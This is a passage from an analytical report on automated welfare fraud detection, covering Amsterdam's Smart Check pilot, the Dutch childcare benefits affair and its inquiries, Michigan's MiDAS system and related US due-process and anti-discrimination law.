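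The pilot itself better supports the second reading. It gives no reason to expect the next model to succeed, though a few months of results from one badly calibrated model cannot show that every such model will fail. A city that wants to score people should have to show that scoring helps. Smart Check's best results came from tests on past applications, and it did not repeat them on new ones. Any later model would also need a live test, in which real people would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

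### What a better trial would need

A fairer comparison would assign applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, and have investigators judge them without knowing which method had chosen them. It would also send some applications for investigation at random, to show what each method missed. The trial would have to be large, because distinguishing a hit rate of 50% from one of 60% takes about 400 investigations per method. If each method flagged 7% of applications, the city would need about 5,700 applications per method, or roughly two years' worth at the pilot's pace.

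Amsterdam has planned a more modest trial that involves no risk score. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council from about mid-2024, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to the usual ones, which staff start when something in a case raises doubts. By comparing the two, the city hoped to see whether bias affects whom its staff check. The city does not appear to have published any results, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, has ruled out using AI again to evaluate applicants.

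## What official inquiries found in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amsterdam's officials looked for bias before their model reached most applicants. The Dutch tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, did not, and it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. The affair brought down the government in January 2021 and has become a standard example of discrimination by algorithm. Findings from official inquiries suggest that this account is too simple, because the algorithm was only one of several ways Toeslagen used nationality.

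### How a small error became a large debt

The childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The state pays from about a third of the cost for families with high incomes to 96% for those with the lowest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority investigated it.

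Parents estimate their income and childcare hours in advance, and Toeslagen pays based on these estimates. It sets the final amount only after the tax office has assessed the year's income. Until then, the parent carries the risk of any mistake, as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2022), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains in its preliminary study of whether Toeslagen's methods had discriminatory effects.

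This design relied on trust, because officials paid claims before checking them. A criminal group exploited it by bringing people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with some cash. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly for political reasons, and the Bulgarian case increased that focus.

Small errors could leave families with large debts for two reasons. First, Toeslagen treated the right to the benefit as all or nothing, so a family could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. Second, the law required Toeslagen to recover any overpayment in full.

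Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year. A parent on a very low income receives €14,400 and must pay the remaining €600 herself. If she pays only €400, Toeslagen reclaims the full €14,400 over a €200 shortfall. A rich parent who makes the same mistake must repay about €5,000. The rule therefore cost poor families the most, even when officials applied it the same way to everyone.

Being labelled a fraudster could make a parent's debt harder to repay, and officials could apply the label however minor the error. Amnesty International found that if such a parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, Toeslagen added a finding of "intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Normally a parent could repay in 24 equal instalments, which would be €600 a month in the example, or ask for a plan based on what she could afford. A parent with this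 finding could not get the affordable plan and, by Amnesty's account, could not repay in instalments at all.

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Toeslagen had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost, which gave officials a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right. In 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh towards 232 families. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

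### Five routes to a check

The College voor de Rechten van de Mens distinguished several ways in which a parent's file could reach an official in 2014 and 2018.

| Route | How it selected files |
|---|---|
| Risk classification model | The highest scores among new applications and changes |
| Thematic checks | Simple search rules that staff ran at intervals, such as a rule that selected very large benefits |
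| Automatic stops | Missing information, or a contradiction such as two claims for the same child |
| Final settlement | Cases in which the computer could not calculate the final amount |
| Fraud investigations | Tips, irregularities found in other files, or reports from other agencies |

Only the first route used a trained model. The rule about large benefits was known as the "high benefit, high risk" principle. Because the routes overlapped, a parent who received a demand for documents usually could not tell which route had led to it.

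### Second nationalities kept on file

The most detailed account of how Toeslagen used nationality is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020. The authority's investigators visited Toeslagen's offices twice, inspected its computer systems and questioned current and former staff.

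Toeslagen needs some information about nationality, because foreigners can get the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But a second nationality does not affect a Dutch citizen's eligibility. The population register listed Dutch citizens' second nationalities until January 2014, and Toeslagen had copied them into its own system. It kept them after the register stopped listing them.

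On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, that system recorded two nationalities for 1.4 million people. The system covered the whole population, not just suspects or parents, and the tax authority could no longer work out how many of the 1.4 million were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit. In January 2020, a second nationality was still on file for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for the benefit.

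Storing applicants' second nationalities let staff search for them, though storage alone did not change anyone's chance of being checked. Outsiders could not easily find out that the data was stored. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen acknowledged that its earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

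### The Dutch/non-Dutch indicator

The risk classification model scored every new application and every change to an existing one from 2013 until 2019. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each training run produced a scorecard, a table of points for several dozen risk indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The director said the purpose was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments, much as Amsterdam later hoped to do.

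One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In the scorecard for May 2018, the two possible answers were worth 8 points and −1 point. An applicant without Dutch nationality got a higher risk score than an otherwise identical Dutch applicant, whatever the foreign nationality was. Applicants who held both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

The indicator was also a poor guide to whether someone qualified. A German registered with a Dutch municipality was entitled to the benefit on the same terms as a Dutch citizen, but received the same score as a foreigner with no right to live in the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have predicted entitlement more accurately by combining nationality with registration and residence status.

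According to the director, being foreign could not produce a high score without other indicators. Its effect on the chance of a check therefore depended on how many applicants were close enough to the cut-off for nine points to matter, which cannot be determined from the scorecard alone. A member of staff told the regulator that officials reviewed the 100 highest-scoring applications out of all those scored in a month. Toeslagen said instead that it reviewed, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that.

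If the first description is right, the model led to about 1,200 reviews a year, or one for every 490 households. Even if non-Dutch parents made up a tenth of recipients and received all of these reviews, about 2% of non-Dutch households would have been reviewed each year. Those selected would still have been treated unfairly, but so few reviews would be unlikely to explain on their own how tens of thousands of families came to harm.

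A review usually meant a request for documents and could delay payment. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2022 that the reviewing officials received only a citizen service number and did not know why the model had selected the case. However, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff who reviewed selected applications also looked at the applicant's nationality in Toeslagen's system, so any prejudice could still affect the review.

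The regulator could document the indicator for whether an applicant was Dutch only from March 2016, because Toeslagen had kept no records of earlier training. The tax authority, though, said it had used the indicator since 2013. Toeslagen removed it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

### Searches by nationality

Officials who were looking for organised fraud used nationality much more freely, and here second nationalities did come in. The regulator described three practices.

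In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of all benefit applicants by nationality. A sudden rise in applications from one group, together with login details known from an earlier fraud case, could start an investigation. In one email, a staff member proposed an overview of applications by "ethnicity". The tax authority later said he had meant nationality. Nobody can establish how often the counts took place or what staff did with them, because the official responsible had deleted the files, citing the GDPR. Only one spreadsheet survived, among an employee's own files and emails.

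The second practice involved the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that the tax authority set up in 2013 to pursue organisers of fraud, often childcare agencies. When a tip came in about an agency, staff pulled the records of the parents connected to it, including both nationality fields, and drew up an overview of the nationalities in the group. They reasoned that people from the same environment, with family ties or a common nationality, might be taking part in organised abuse.

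This could expose a parent to a check because of the childcare agency she had chosen. An agency with a Turkish-Dutch owner may well attract Turkish-Dutch families, but under the theory this ordinary fact became a possible sign of conspiracy. CAF staff sometimes also asked for the model's risk scores to add to their information about a group. The tax authority said that staff never used the scores to choose cases, but a parent's nationality could still count twice, in the overview and in her score.

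The regulator found no evidence that recording nationality had ever helped an investigation. It also read the minutes of the staff meetings that decided on next steps between March 2018 and April 2019, and found no sign that nationality had influenced those decisions. This is some evidence that the practice did less damage in its last year than it might have. But the team had been working since 2013, and the minutes don't cover its first years.

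The third practice was to search for everyone of a single nationality. Tax inspectors had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, all sent from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected that somebody was taking advantage of Ghanaians. In January 2014 Toeslagen responded by requesting data on all Ghanaian nationals who had recently applied for a benefit, 6,047 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. The analysis showed no clear link between nationality and abuse and suggested that location was a likelier explanation.

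A month later, staff searched for Bulgarian applicants after two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again. They found 363 people who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. They classed 246 of them, about two thirds, as risky and decided to send each a "counter letter". For this small group, the search probably affected the chance of scrutiny far more than the model did.

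Toeslagen left nationality out of its written overviews from April 2018 and stopped requesting it for fraud investigations in June 2019. The tax authority admitted it had gone too far.

### FSV and the Risk Analysis Model

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) was a register that the wider tax authority kept of people it linked to possible fraud. Newspapers called it a blacklist, and it held information on about 270,000 people when the authority shut it down in February 2020. Unlike the risk score, an entry stayed with a person after the application that had caused it, and officials in other parts of the tax authority could see it. An entry could lead to closer checks and to the refusal of a payment plan. In 2022 the government acknowledged that the tax authority's conduct in connection with FSV had included forms of institutional racism.

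The tax authority also had a Risk Analysis Model, which was linked to FSV and which the consulting firm KPMG examined in 2025. Despite its similar name, it was separate from the risk classification model, so the points in the childcare scorecard do not show how it worked. Nobody appears to have established what effect it had on a childcare parent's chance of a check.

People played a part in both systems, contrary to the common picture of a computer that picked out foreign parents on its own. Their role is clearest in FSV, where one official's suspicion of a person in one matter could affect how a colleague treated that person in another.

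### Nationality or race

The data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had acted unlawfully by keeping the second nationalities, using the indicator in the model, and using nationality in the search for organised fraud. It called the last two discriminatory. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister recalled that the government had accepted these conclusions in 2020 and had left the consequences to the regulator (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). After the report, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in a decision dated 25 November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million over FSV. Both fines were based on the rule that an organisation must handle personal data lawfully and fairly.

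The inquiries agree that Toeslagen discriminated, but they describe the discrimination differently. The regulator found discrimination by nationality but too little evidence of discrimination by race. It could not establish that Toeslagen had intended to distinguish by ethnic origin or could have foreseen such an effect. Amnesty International called the use of the indicator racial profiling, because it rested on the assumption that people of certain origins were more likely to break the rules. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens held that a difference between people of foreign and Dutch origin counts as a distinction by race under Dutch equality law.

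The regulator and the Institute disagreed partly over legal definitions and partly because they examined different evidence. The regulator studied how officials and systems used nationality data, while the Institute studied which parents came under scrutiny. The student grant checks showed that a practice can burden people of foreign origin even if no one involved looks at their nationality.

### Parents of foreign and Dutch origin

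Dozens of parents had complained to the Institute since December 2020. Before ruling on the complaints, it examined whether parents of foreign origin had generally been more exposed to Toeslagen's harsh approach. Its researchers analysed the data on laptops at Toeslagen's offices. Toeslagen reviewed their code but did not see their interpretation before publication in September 2022.

They counted a parent as of foreign origin if she had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had received her citizen number as an immigrant after 1 January 1989. Everyone else counted as of Dutch origin. A woman born in Rotterdam to Surinamese parents, with only Dutch nationality, would be in the Dutch group. If officials treated people like her with more suspicion, because of their names for instance, the comparison would understate the gap. The statistics on student grants avoided this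 problem by using parents' birthplace.

The study compared the two groups at three points: selection for a check, the finding of intent or gross negligence, and registration in FSV. For checks, it looked at the risk classification model, CAF investigations, final settlement and the rule on large benefits. It found a structural disadvantage for parents of foreign origin. According to the tax news site Nextens, they were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters.

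That ratio does not measure the effect of the model, because the study covered checks unrelated to it. It also doesn't show why the groups differed. Parents of foreign origin may more often have had low incomes and so received larger benefits, which would have brought them under the "high benefit, high risk" rule. The Institute deliberately set such explanations aside at this stage. Under equality law, a large enough gap creates a presumption of discrimination, and the other side then has to rebut the presumption or justify the gap.

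This immediately shifted the burden of proof from individual parents to Toeslagen, which had to prove that a parent's origin had played no part, for example by showing that an official had opened her file because the same child appeared in two claims. Nextens reported that the government had wanted to avoid this reversal. Since 2023 the Institute has ruled on individual complaints and found discrimination in some of them. Its rulings are not binding, but a parent can use one in court or in a claim for damages.

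### Compensation

Most compensation does not depend on proof of discrimination. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 under a scheme it announced around the turn of 2021, and those who lost more can claim the difference. By mid-2021, the government had paid 19,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims.

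At €30,000 each, the minimum payments alone would come to more than €1.2 billion. The full cost is much higher because it includes larger losses, debts, payments to children and the work of assessing each case. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme warned in May 2026 that repairing the damage done by profiling can cost billions. The compensation operation was still running that year, long after the model produced its last scores, so some parents have waited longer for compensation than Toeslagen spent pursuing them.

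Statistics Netherlands found that almost half of the recognised victims were born outside the Netherlands. This figure covers only people who successfully applied for compensation, and some groups may have been more likely to apply than others. It also reflects the combined effect of checks, repayment demands and labels, so it cannot be attributed to the scorecard.

### Whether an algorithm caused the scandal

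Amnesty International's report did much to spread the idea that an algorithm caused the scandal, but it describes the model as a small but important part of the affair and does not attribute all of the harm to it. There are several reasons to think that even this is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

At 100 reviews a month, the model would have led to at most 8,400 reviews between 2013 and 2019. Even if every review had ended in a wrongful demand, that would account for only about a fifth of the recognised victims. The real number of reviews may have been higher, since Toeslagen also described a cut-off of 0.8. But many parents came under suspicion through CAF, which the tax authority said started from tips about agencies.

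The citizenship indicator also can't explain why some people were affected. Amnesty International cites reporting that many victims were Caribbean Dutch. Most people from the Caribbean part of the kingdom are Dutch citizens, and the model would have treated them as such. Other indicators may have raised their scores, or an agency, a rule or an official may have brought them under suspicion.

Toeslagen's all-or-nothing recovery practice, rather than the model, turned small shortfalls into ruinous debts. If Toeslagen had reclaimed only the shortfall, these debts would have been small too. The same practice would have harmed parents selected at random, though random selection would have spread the harm more evenly.

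The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers, officials and others in 2020 focused on the law and how it was carried out. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised parliament for passing rules that left no room for individual circumstances, and officials for applying them without mercy. The committee did not examine whether the harsh approach had affected all groups equally, which is one reason the Institute did its own study. A separate advisory committee had already concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

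The committee also blamed the courts. For years the Council of State, which hears final appeals in these cases, accepted that the law required full repayment. Parents who appealed usually lost, and each ruling gave Toeslagen another reason to continue. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the law allowed officials to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. The statute had not changed, so this reading had been possible all along. Parliament has since amended the law so that officials can take the consequences for a parent into account.

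In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion about several decades of Dutch fraud policy. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") found that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect citizens, and warned that this could happen again. These findings make it hard to argue that better software would have prevented the affair.

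Amnesty International is right that the model's selection of files still mattered, because a family whose paperwork nobody examined did not have to repay anything over a missing signature. Under such a harsh rule, even a small difference in the chance of a check changed a family's chance of financial ruin. Suppose one in five files in each of two groups contains a trivial error, and officials review 1% of one group and 3% of the other. Then 0.2% of the first group and 0.6% of the second face full repayment, although both groups filled in their forms equally well.

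Amnesty International goes further than the evidence when it calls the model a black box that could change itself without explicit programming. The model was a black box for parents and for the officials who reviewed its selections. But staff who worked on it had a scorecard with a line for nationality, and the regulator obtained eight such scorecards covering about three years. Someone could have read that line and asked whether it should be there. Nobody seems to have removed it until it stopped being useful, which suggests a lack of concern more than a lack of information.

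### What the records cannot settle

The best source on the people the model selected is an analysis that the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) sent to parliament that April. It covers the parents whose files officials reviewed by hand after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens cites it as further confirmation that foreign characteristics may have played a part in selection. But a description of the people selected does not show whom the model would have selected without the nationality indicator.

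The scorecard adds up points, so an analyst with the old applications could in principle measure the effect of nationality by scoring them again with everyone marked as Dutch and counting how many fell below the cut-off, as Lighthouse did with sex and other traits in Rotterdam. The count would still leave out the effect of any proxies for nationality among the other indicators. It also could not cover the years before March 2016 unless somebody found the missing scorecards.

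It is also unclear whether non-Dutch applicants really made more mistakes. The tax authority implied, when explaining why it removed the indicator, that the indicator had once been predictive, and said that better public information and a better application form had since reduced errors. That is plausible, because a confusing form is likely to cause more trouble for people who read Dutch poorly. But the training examples may have come partly from earlier checks that already concentrated on foreigners, and only a random sample of applications from those years could show whether this explains the apparent difference.

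## US automated benefit systems: errors, race and the law

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to look for suspected fraud, rule on whether the claimant was guilty and start collecting the money. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, officials decided what happened to the parents a computer had picked out. The contract to build MiDAS was worth more than $47 million. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

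### From a wage record to a fraud finding

In a 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, one of the lawsuits that followed, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system applied fixed rules, which the agency had drawn up and called logic trees.

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between the benefits someone had received and the wages their employers had reported. MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, which produces false discrepancies for people with irregular earnings. The program searched back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming.

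The idea of spreading wages came from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that recommended it to the agency for cases in which neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff avoided fraud findings because they thought them too punitive. But it advised having an examiner review each decision the computer recommended, and using a questionnaire that told claimants plainly that the agency suspected fraud. The agency instead let the computer decide tens of thousands of cases alone, and its new questionnaire did not contain the word "fraud".

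According to the dissenting judge in a 2023 appeal (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*), that questionnaire first asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. It then asked, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", and offered eight answers. MiDAS ignored a "no" to the first question and based its decision on the answer to the second.

| Claimant's response | What MiDAS did |
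|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
| Had not been paid yet when reporting; gave net pay instead of gross; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported | Found a mistake and demanded repayment |
| Other | Took the case out of the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days | Found fraud |

Most of the answers claimants could tick explain why they misreported income, which is not what the question asks. A claimant who honestly ticked that she had needed the money got a fraud finding, although MiDAS could not assess whether anyone had intended to deceive. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings were against people who had not replied.

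People had ordinary reasons not to reply. The agency sent the forms to the last address on file, however old, or posted them in online accounts that former claimants had little reason to open. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. The notice of the fraud finding gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that over 90% of calls to it went unanswered.

A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for the overpaid benefits, a penalty of two to four times that amount depending on the size of the overpayment, and interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never noticed the questionnaire in her online account, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. The dissenting judge calculated that if $400 of benefits were judged fraudulent four years later, the claimant would owe $3,232. If a claimant did not pay, MiDAS had the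 claimant's tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then garnish the claimant's wages.

### The 93% figure

In December 2016 the state reported that it had reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and overturned 93% of them. FOX 17 (2016) attributed the review to the agency, while later court opinions attributed it to Michigan's Auditor General. The 93% figure, the best-known fact about MiDAS, covers only some of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all unappealed findings from those two years.

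| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, computer alone (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases that an investigator also handled | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. If the first batch was part of the 40,195 computer-only cases, the reversal rate among the rest was about 75%. These rates are below the 93% figure, but still extremely high for a system that accused people of dishonesty.

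The cases with an investigator matter as much as the others because they test the usual defence that a person makes the decision. The agency still had to reverse nearly half of the findings in these cases. Staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that a missing reply meant fraud, so they added little independent judgement.

A reversed fraud finding does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), makes this hard to accept in full. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals it covers, all in cases with some staff involvement, the original finding depended on wages averaged over a quarter,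 a method the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, without which it could not know whether it had overpaid the claimant at all.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people whose findings it reversed got no refund because it had collected nothing from them. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The dissenting judge attributed a $152 million increase to the period of automatic decisions, but this appears to be the same growth counted from 2011, two years before MiDAS began. Kohl, a law professor who specialises in unemployment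 insurance, argues that the state improperly seized claimants' funds to raise money for itself. The fund's growth gave Michigan a financial incentive to impose high penalties, but it does not prove that money was the motive.

### Bauserman and Cahoo

An early federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement under which Michigan suspended collection and agreed to review its automated findings. The state later banned by law fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Two further lawsuits sought damages, both relying mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people fair notice and a hearing before it takes their property.

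Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and later returned the money. He sued in state court on behalf of everyone in his position.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution. They made exceptions for rights that the constitution leaves to another branch of government to enforce and for cases in which another adequate remedy exists. The main dissent argued that only the legislature may create such claims. The court decided only whether the allegations, if proved, would support a claim,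 not whether the agency had violated anyone's rights.

The state settled three months later for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). There were about 3,000 plaintiffs (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), so the settlement averages about $6,700 each before any legal costs. They were a small fraction of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency reviewed, partly because the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in the same case in 2019 that claimants had six months to sue from when the state first took their property. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that this ruling reduced the number of people it could pay.

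*Cahoo* began in federal court in 2017 as a suit against agency staff and the companies that had helped to build MiDAS. According to Midpage's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the plaintiffs also claimed violations of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by the state. On the first appeal, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, let only the due process claim continue (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019).

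The district court then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because it would have had to find out who had received the notices. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the questionnaires did not adequately tell claimants that the agency suspected them of fraud. It left a jury to decide whether two senior officials were responsible.

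The appeals court disagreed in 2023, by two votes to one. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and the state took their money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The majority found no earlier case that made the state's conduct clearly unlawful, so it did not decide whether it was unlawful, though it called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when MiDAS issued its decision, so a later right of appeal could not cure it.

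Her view fits better with what claimants went through, since a notice sent to an old address gave them no real chance to appeal. But the plaintiffs were awkward test cases. Kristen Mendyk admitted that she had mistakenly misreported her wages and had failed to keep her address up to date. The remaining claims, against the contractors, ended in a settlement in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*).

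### A case won on procedure in Arkansas

Arkansas used a formula to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The formula replaced nurses' judgement and cut many people's hours sharply. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipient who wrote to the state asking it to go back to having people do the assessments, after nobody could explain why her hours had gone down. A state court invalidated the formula, and Arkansas abandoned it three years after introducing it.

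The recipients won because the state had not given people proper notice of the rule change. The Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026) notes that the court did not find the formula itself wrong. A victory on this ground can stop a system quickly, but a state could lawfully adopt the same formula again after giving proper notice.

### Who bore the errors

The Michigan record proves that MiDAS made errors on a very large scale and that the agency gave poor notice, but not that black, disabled or poor claimants suffered more than others. Nobody appears to have published the fraud findings or reversals broken down by race, disability or income.

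The closest available data on race concern criminal charges. In July 2017 the state dropped charges and arrest warrants against 186 people, and WKAR (2017) reported that all but 10 of them were in Detroit, a city with a large black majority and about 7% of Michigan's population. This shows where prosecutors had brought charges, not whom MiDAS had flagged. Detroit also had high unemployment, so it would have had more than 7% of the claims. To measure a racial disparity, researchers would need the race of all claimants, or at least an estimate from names and addresses like the one economists made for American tax audits.

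There are good reasons to expect a disparity. MiDAS penalised irregular earnings, outdated addresses and unanswered letters, all of which are probably more common among poor people. *Recommendation 1*, from U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology, warns that common identity checks in unemployment systems disproportionately flag people of colour. It recommends, for example, that agencies stop suspecting fraud solely because an internet address appears to be in another state.

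In November 2023, the U.S. Department of Labor told states to document and investigate each case in which automated matching flagged someone as suspicious, and then to analyse the data. MuckRock quotes the instruction from the department's guidance, *Equitable Access in the Unemployment Insurance (UI) Program*, which has since been rescinded.

For her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks spent time with people who had dealt with three automated systems: welfare eligibility in Indiana, a registry of homeless people in Los Angeles, and a score predicting which children were at risk of abuse. In a review, Russell-Prywata notes that Eubanks puts these people's stories at the centre and uses statistics alongside them.

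Indiana replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres, and a million benefit denials followed within three years, Eubanks told NPR (2018). The state cut off one recipient, Omega Young, for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or rent, and she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

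Young's case shows how one wrong decision can lead to several other losses, which a false positive rate does not measure. The case does not show how often this happened, and the million denials include people who did not qualify. Fieldwork of this kind also cannot establish whether black or disabled applicants fared worse than other poor applicants, because it does not compare similar people from each group. It can suggest what to measure, such as how many people lose a benefit because they missed a call or a deadline.

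### Due process and the Matching Act

American law gives people in Young's or Bauserman's position some strong procedural rights. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a broader test, in which courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

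A reversal rate of 85% is strong evidence of a high risk of error, but who bears that risk is not part of the test. A state that sent clear letters and held fair hearings would probably pass even if its rules led it to accuse one ethnic group far more often than another.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulates data linkage by amending the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records that federal agencies keep about people. An agency that wants to match federal records to check benefits must first sign a written agreement stating the purpose, legal authority and expected savings, and a board within the agency must approve it. Officials must normally verify a match independently before they cut or refuse a benefit, and must give the person notice and time to contest the finding.

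These rules would have forbidden most of what MiDAS did, but they probably did not apply to it, because its central comparison used wage reports and claims that the state itself held. The rules also do not address unequal effects. An agency could run its matches only on benefits that mostly black families receive and still comply fully, as long as it verified each match carefully.

### Title VI after Sandoval

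Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 comes closest to addressing this kind of discrimination. It forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, such as state unemployment insurance and Medicaid. It does not cover sex or disability, though other federal laws do, and no federal civil rights law protects poor people as such.

The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, federal agencies' regulations also barred funded programmes from using methods with a discriminatory effect. Such an effect is called disparate impact in American law and resembles indirect discrimination in European law.

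*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) concerned Alabama's policy of offering driving tests only in English, which Martha Sandoval argued had a discriminatory effect on people born abroad. The Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination but cannot sue to enforce its regulations against discriminatory effects. It assumed, without deciding, that those regulations were valid. Since the ruling, a claimant harmed by a skewed fraud score who cannot prove intent can only complain under Title VI to the federal agency that funds the programme, which may not act.

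The Constitution's equal protection clause also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish. The Supreme Court has held that officials must have acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A black claimant in Michigan would have had to show that the agency chose its logic trees at least partly to harm black people.

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose such liability. On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations. The change took effect the same day, and the department did not invite public comment first. It said it would no longer pursue the organisations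 it funds over unintended discriminatory effects.

The rule changed only the Justice Department's regulations. Other departments fund unemployment insurance and Medicaid and have separate Title VI regulations, but the executive order directed the Attorney General to start repealing or amending those too.

The department's first main argument was that regulations cannot forbid what the statute permits, which is a serious point after *Sandoval*. Its second was that fear of liability pushes organisations to study the racial effects of their policies and then to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution forbids. That argument is less convincing for fraud detection, because research on tax audits showed that changing what a selection rule looks for can remove a racial gap without using anyone's race. But researchers had to measure the gap first, and the department counts the cost of such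 studies among its reasons for dropping the rule.

### Pooling federal records since 2025

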